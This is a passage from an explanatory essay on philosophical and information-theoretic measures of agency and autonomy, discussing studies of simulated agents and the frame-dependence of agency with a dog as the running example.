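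| How the part sets its next state | Uncertainty given the surroundings | Uncertainty given its present state as well | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the surroundings | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Tosses a fresh coin | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Flips its own last state | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

A value of zero makes sense for copying, because the surroundings determine everything the part does. It also makes sense for the coin toss, because a purely random movement doesn't seem to come from the agent.

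A high score is not enough to make something an agent. A light that blinks on and off just flips its own last state, yet it gets the highest score a one-bit system can have. A coin lying untouched on a shelf gets the same score if we don't know which side is up, because we can predict its next state from its present one but not from its surroundings. A clock hand with twelve positions scores higher still, at about 3.6 bits.

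The measure also goes wrong when a system affects its surroundings. Suppose the blinking light shines on a wall. If we know whether the wall was just bright or dark, we can predict what the light will do next, so the light's present state adds no information and its score falls to 0, even though it controls the wall's brightness completely. For a system with full control of its surroundings, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend leaving the surroundings out and measuring only how much information the system's present state gives about its next state. The light's score is then 1 bit again.

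Most animals lie somewhere between the light that controls its wall and the part that copies its surroundings. If a dog and its owner affect each other's behaviour, observation alone may not show which of them produced the pattern. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of the measure for cases where we know how the system and its surroundings interact. They say it removes this ambiguity but doesn't solve the problem of joint causes. Suppose a part changes whenever its surroundings are on and otherwise stays as it is. The original measure gives it 1 bit, or 0 if we leave out the surroundings. Neither figure seems right, because the part and its surroundings determine its next state together. Similarly, if a dog gets up for a rustle only when it is hungry, the rustle and the hunger cause the action together.

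*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) applied this measure and many others to 97 simulated agents that could all follow a path through a grid. At each corner, a symbol indicated whether to turn left or right. The symbols' meanings were fixed in the easiest version of the task but changed between trials in the harder versions, where it helped to find out the current meaning and remember it. Agents from the easiest version scored close to 0 bits, and agents from the harder versions scored about 1 bit.

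Albantakis thinks that the extra bit is probably the agent's memory of what the symbols mean. The agent got that memory from its surroundings, and it counted as the agent's own only because her calculation took in just the last four steps of input. With a longer history, the score might fall to zero. If the history goes back far enough, she warns, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. (A fresh coin toss scores nothing, but a toss whose result the system keeps would still count.)

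How much of an action seems to come from inside can depend on how far back the surroundings are taken to extend. A dog might go to the kitchen because it remembers getting biscuits there last month. If its surroundings include only the last hour, the memory seems to come from inside. If they include the last year, they include the biscuits themselves, and the memory may add little. Albantakis argues that memory should count for something, because it frees an animal from its immediate surroundings. That seems right, since the dog is doing more than reacting to the noises of the moment, even if every part of its memory came from outside.

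### Following an action back through a small brain

Bertschinger's measure covers a system's behaviour over many steps. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, developed a way to trace the causes of a single action. They used simulated agents with brains of at most eight units (two sensors, two motors and four internal units), each either on or off. The agents have no randomness, so the state of the sensors and internal units at one moment fully determines what the motors do next.

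Each agent sits at the bottom of a grid 35 squares wide and 16 high. A block falls diagonally to the left or right, and the agent moves sideways to catch blocks of some widths and avoid others. A sensor comes on when the block is directly above it. For each version of the task, the researchers evolved 50 populations of 100 agents for 30,000 generations, with more successful agents more likely to leave descendants.

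Juel and colleagues looked for the causes of an action by finding the combination of units whose earlier state the action makes most probable, compared with what one would otherwise expect. In a simplified example, a motor comes on only when one sensor and one internal unit are both on. These two units have four equally likely states, and only one turns the motor on. If we see the motor on, the probability that both units were on rises from 1/4 to 1. This is a fourfold increase, so the strength of the cause is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Because one of the two units is internal, they would count half of this strength as coming from inside.

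They then treated the units in that cause as an effect, looked for its causes one step earlier, and repeated this for up to fifteen steps. They stopped sooner if only sensors were left, because at that point the chain had led out of the agent. The results for the whole chain, counting only the more successful one-sensor agents, were:

| Version of the task | Sensors | Length of the causal chain | Share of the causing that was internal |
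|---|---|---|---|
| Catch width 1, avoid width 3 | 2 | Shortest | The baseline |
| Catch widths 1 and 4, avoid widths 2 and 3 | 2 | Longer | About the same |
| Catch width 1, avoid width 3 | 1 | Longer | Higher |

Both harder versions require more memory, and in both the chain of causes stayed inside the agent for longer. But only the loss of a sensor raised the internal share. Agents that had to tell four kinds of block apart relied more on both their sensors and their internal units. The one-sensor task was also the hardest to evolve for, with agents in only 11 of its 50 populations succeeding in at least 80 per cent of trials, compared with 49 and 48 for the other versions. The evidence for a higher internal share therefore comes from a small group.

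The method can also distinguish actions that look identical. One agent moved right at step 15 of a trial and again at step 32. One of its sensors was off both times and was directly connected to both motors, but it helped cause only the later move. Similarly, a dog might walk to the kitchen on Monday because of a smell and on Tuesday because it remembers Monday.

This is a good way to give "it came from the agent" a meaning without requiring a gap in the causes. But like Bertschinger's measure, it can treat a very simple mechanism as acting from within. If an internal unit drove a motor by repeatedly reversing its own last state, the causal chain would stay inside for all fifteen steps. A blinking light would likewise appear to act entirely from within. Tracing back only fifteen steps also leaves out the 30,000 generations in which the surroundings shaped the agent's connections. In Dretske's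 terms, the method finds triggering causes but leaves out most of the structuring ones.

Juel and colleagues point out that they decided beforehand which units belonged to the agent, and that philosophers still disagree about whether the causes of a cause are also causes of its effect. They suggest finding the agent's border with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Roughly, the border would enclose the parts that constrain one another more as a whole than they would if divided. But on this theory, a network whose connections run only one way has no such whole, and Albantakis found both one-way networks and networks with loops among the agents that completed every path. So either such a border isn't essential to acting, or some of those networks weren't agents.

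### A law for the "I"

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) want to find what starts an action, not just how much of its cause is internal. They argue that tracing causes back from muscle to nerve cell to earlier nerve cell never leads to a clear starting point. They look instead for a higher-level cause within the system that acts on the lower level.

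The obvious difficulty is that higher-level features usually supervene on lower-level ones, meaning that the higher level can't change unless the lower level does. The average activity of a dog's brain, for example, can't change unless the activity of some nerve cell changes. Ohmura and colleagues show what follows. Let *x* be the state of the lower level and *b*(*x*) the higher-level feature that it fixes. If the next state of *x* depends on both, then:

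next *x* = *p*(*x*, *b*(*x*))

The right-hand side depends only on *x*, so anyone who knows *x* can predict what comes next without the higher level. Ohmura and colleagues conclude from this that the higher level has no causal power of its own. By this strict standard, the patterns that make Potter and Mitchell's nerve cell fire would also have no causal power, because a list of the cell's inputs already contains them.

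They get around the difficulty with equations that the system adjusts itself to satisfy. Suppose a system can double a number or add 3 to it, and an equation requires that the order of the two operations make no difference. Starting from 5, doubling and then adding gives 13, while adding and then doubling gives 16, an error of 3. The system reduces the error by changing the number it adds, and stops when that number is 0 because the error is then 0 too.

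Now suppose that a different equation replaces this one and requires that adding the number twice give the same result as doubling. Starting from 5, the system gets 5 by adding 0 twice and 10 by doubling. The error has returned, so the system moves again until it is adding 2.5. Ohmura and colleagues explain the start of an action in this way. A separate law, which they identify with the "I", determines which equation comes next and doesn't depend on the lower level. They call the system a dual-laws model because one set of laws governs the equations and another governs everything else.

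Whether the law adds a cause depends on what the lower-level description includes. Suppose the system is currently adding 1. If the description includes only that number, we can't tell whether it will fall to 0 or rise to 2.5, because that depends on the equation. The equation is then a cause that the description leaves out. But something has to store the equation, such as a memory cell in a computer. If the description also includes the cell, the number and the cell together determine what happens next, and the cell fixes the equation. By Ohmura and colleagues' own argument, the equation then has no causal power of its own.

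If nothing physical stores the equation, the number changes without a sufficient physical cause, which Ohmura and colleagues say their model does not require. They could correctly reply that the details of the storage don't matter because many different cells could store the same equation. But the same is true of the inputs to the nerve cell, and by their own standard such patterns have no causal power. The higher-level law therefore redescribes part of the lower level that the model had left out. It still usefully describes how a goal stored in one part of a system can change the other parts without being determined by them, but this is ordinary causation between parts, like the effect of hunger cells on a dog's legs.

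The law doesn't supply a first cause either, because each equation depends on the one before. The law would also have to respond to experience. A dog has to be able to change its goal when it hears a bag, and if activity in its ears and brain can change the goal, the law is not independent of the lower level. The model lets other variables influence the law, but these would have to get their information about the bag from somewhere. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet clear how a system comes to have meaningful goals, or how an experimenter could intervene on such states in a real brain.

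### Where the dog ends

The result of this test depended on what counted as the lower level, Albantakis's on how far back the surroundings went, and Juel's on which units belonged to the agent. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had noticed the problem in an early version of their paper on autonomy, writing that their results gave reason to doubt the boundary they had assumed between system and surroundings.

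*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and fifteen colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, generalizes this point. Abel and colleagues adopt the conditions from *Defining Agency*, count adaptation as a separate condition, and argue that applying any of them requires first making a choice. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

An observer first has to decide where to put the boundary between an entity and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The observer also needs a way to identify the source of an action. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. But which thing counts as the source can change with the choice of variables in the causal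 graph.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a goal, because even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal. The last choice is which changes count as adaptation. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs could count as always adapting, because its outputs change with its inputs, or as never adapting, because the rule stays the same.

For the dog, different choices might be:

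| What the observer has to choose | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The dog | The dog and its owner |
| Variables | Include the rustle of the bag | Leave it out |
| Goal | Getting a biscuit | Staying alive |
| Adaptation | Getting up on the evenings when the bag rustles | Going to the garden after the biscuits have moved there |

An system's score on Bertschinger's measure depends on where we draw its boundary, even if everyone's behaviour stays the same. Suppose that the owner rustles the bag every other evening, that we don't know which evenings, and that the dog goes to the kitchen exactly when she does. If the system is the dog, the rustle is part of its surroundings. Once we know whether she rustled the bag today, knowing what the dog did yesterday doesn't help us predict what it will do, so the dog scores 0 bits. If the system is the dog and its owner, nothing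 outside them helps us predict what they will do today, but we can predict it exactly from what they did yesterday, so the pair scores 1 bit. We could also draw the boundary around the dog's spinal cord, and then the command to walk would come from outside the system.

One reply to Abel and colleagues is that an answer can depend on a frame and still be a fact. A passenger who walks forward through a train at 5 kilometres an hour may be moving at 105 relative to the track, and both figures are correct. But physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other, and nobody has one for agency. Abel and colleagues say they have not defined frames mathematically or proved their claim, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

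*Defining Agency* offers a better reply. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer, without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some systems must mark their own boundaries, and their definition suggests how to find those boundaries. The dog's heart and lungs depend on each other. The dog also depends on its owner for food, but the owner's heart and lungs don't depend on the dog, so she belongs to its surroundings. An observer can draw one boundary around the dog and its owner and calculate a score for the pair, but the pair is not another living body.

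This method may find more than one system, so several boundaries can be correct, but that doesn't make every boundary correct. A blind woman and her guide dog depend on each other much more evenly, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow self-maintaining systems to overlap. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk uses their conditions to ask whether a group, or a person together with a machine, can be an autonomous agent, and argues that this kind of approach can show such agency where one based on intentions cannot. If the woman and her guide dog are an agent together, the dog is still an agent by itself.

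Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) make a similar reply about goals in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They object to measures that take a system's goal from outside, because the results are then meaningful to the scientist who chose the goal and not to the system. A dog that doesn't eat will die, whatever goal an observer assigns to it. Some of the dog's norms therefore don't depend on a frame, although this doesn't settle whether it is after a biscuit or just company.

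The replies work less well for adaptation, where somebody still has to choose a period of time, as in Kenton's test. They also work less well for things that don't maintain themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts are fixed together and it does something its designer or an observer finds useful. Nothing about such a robot determines whether its charging station, or a distant computer that plans its route, is part of it. For most robots so far, Abel and colleagues seem to be right that somebody else has to draw the boundary.
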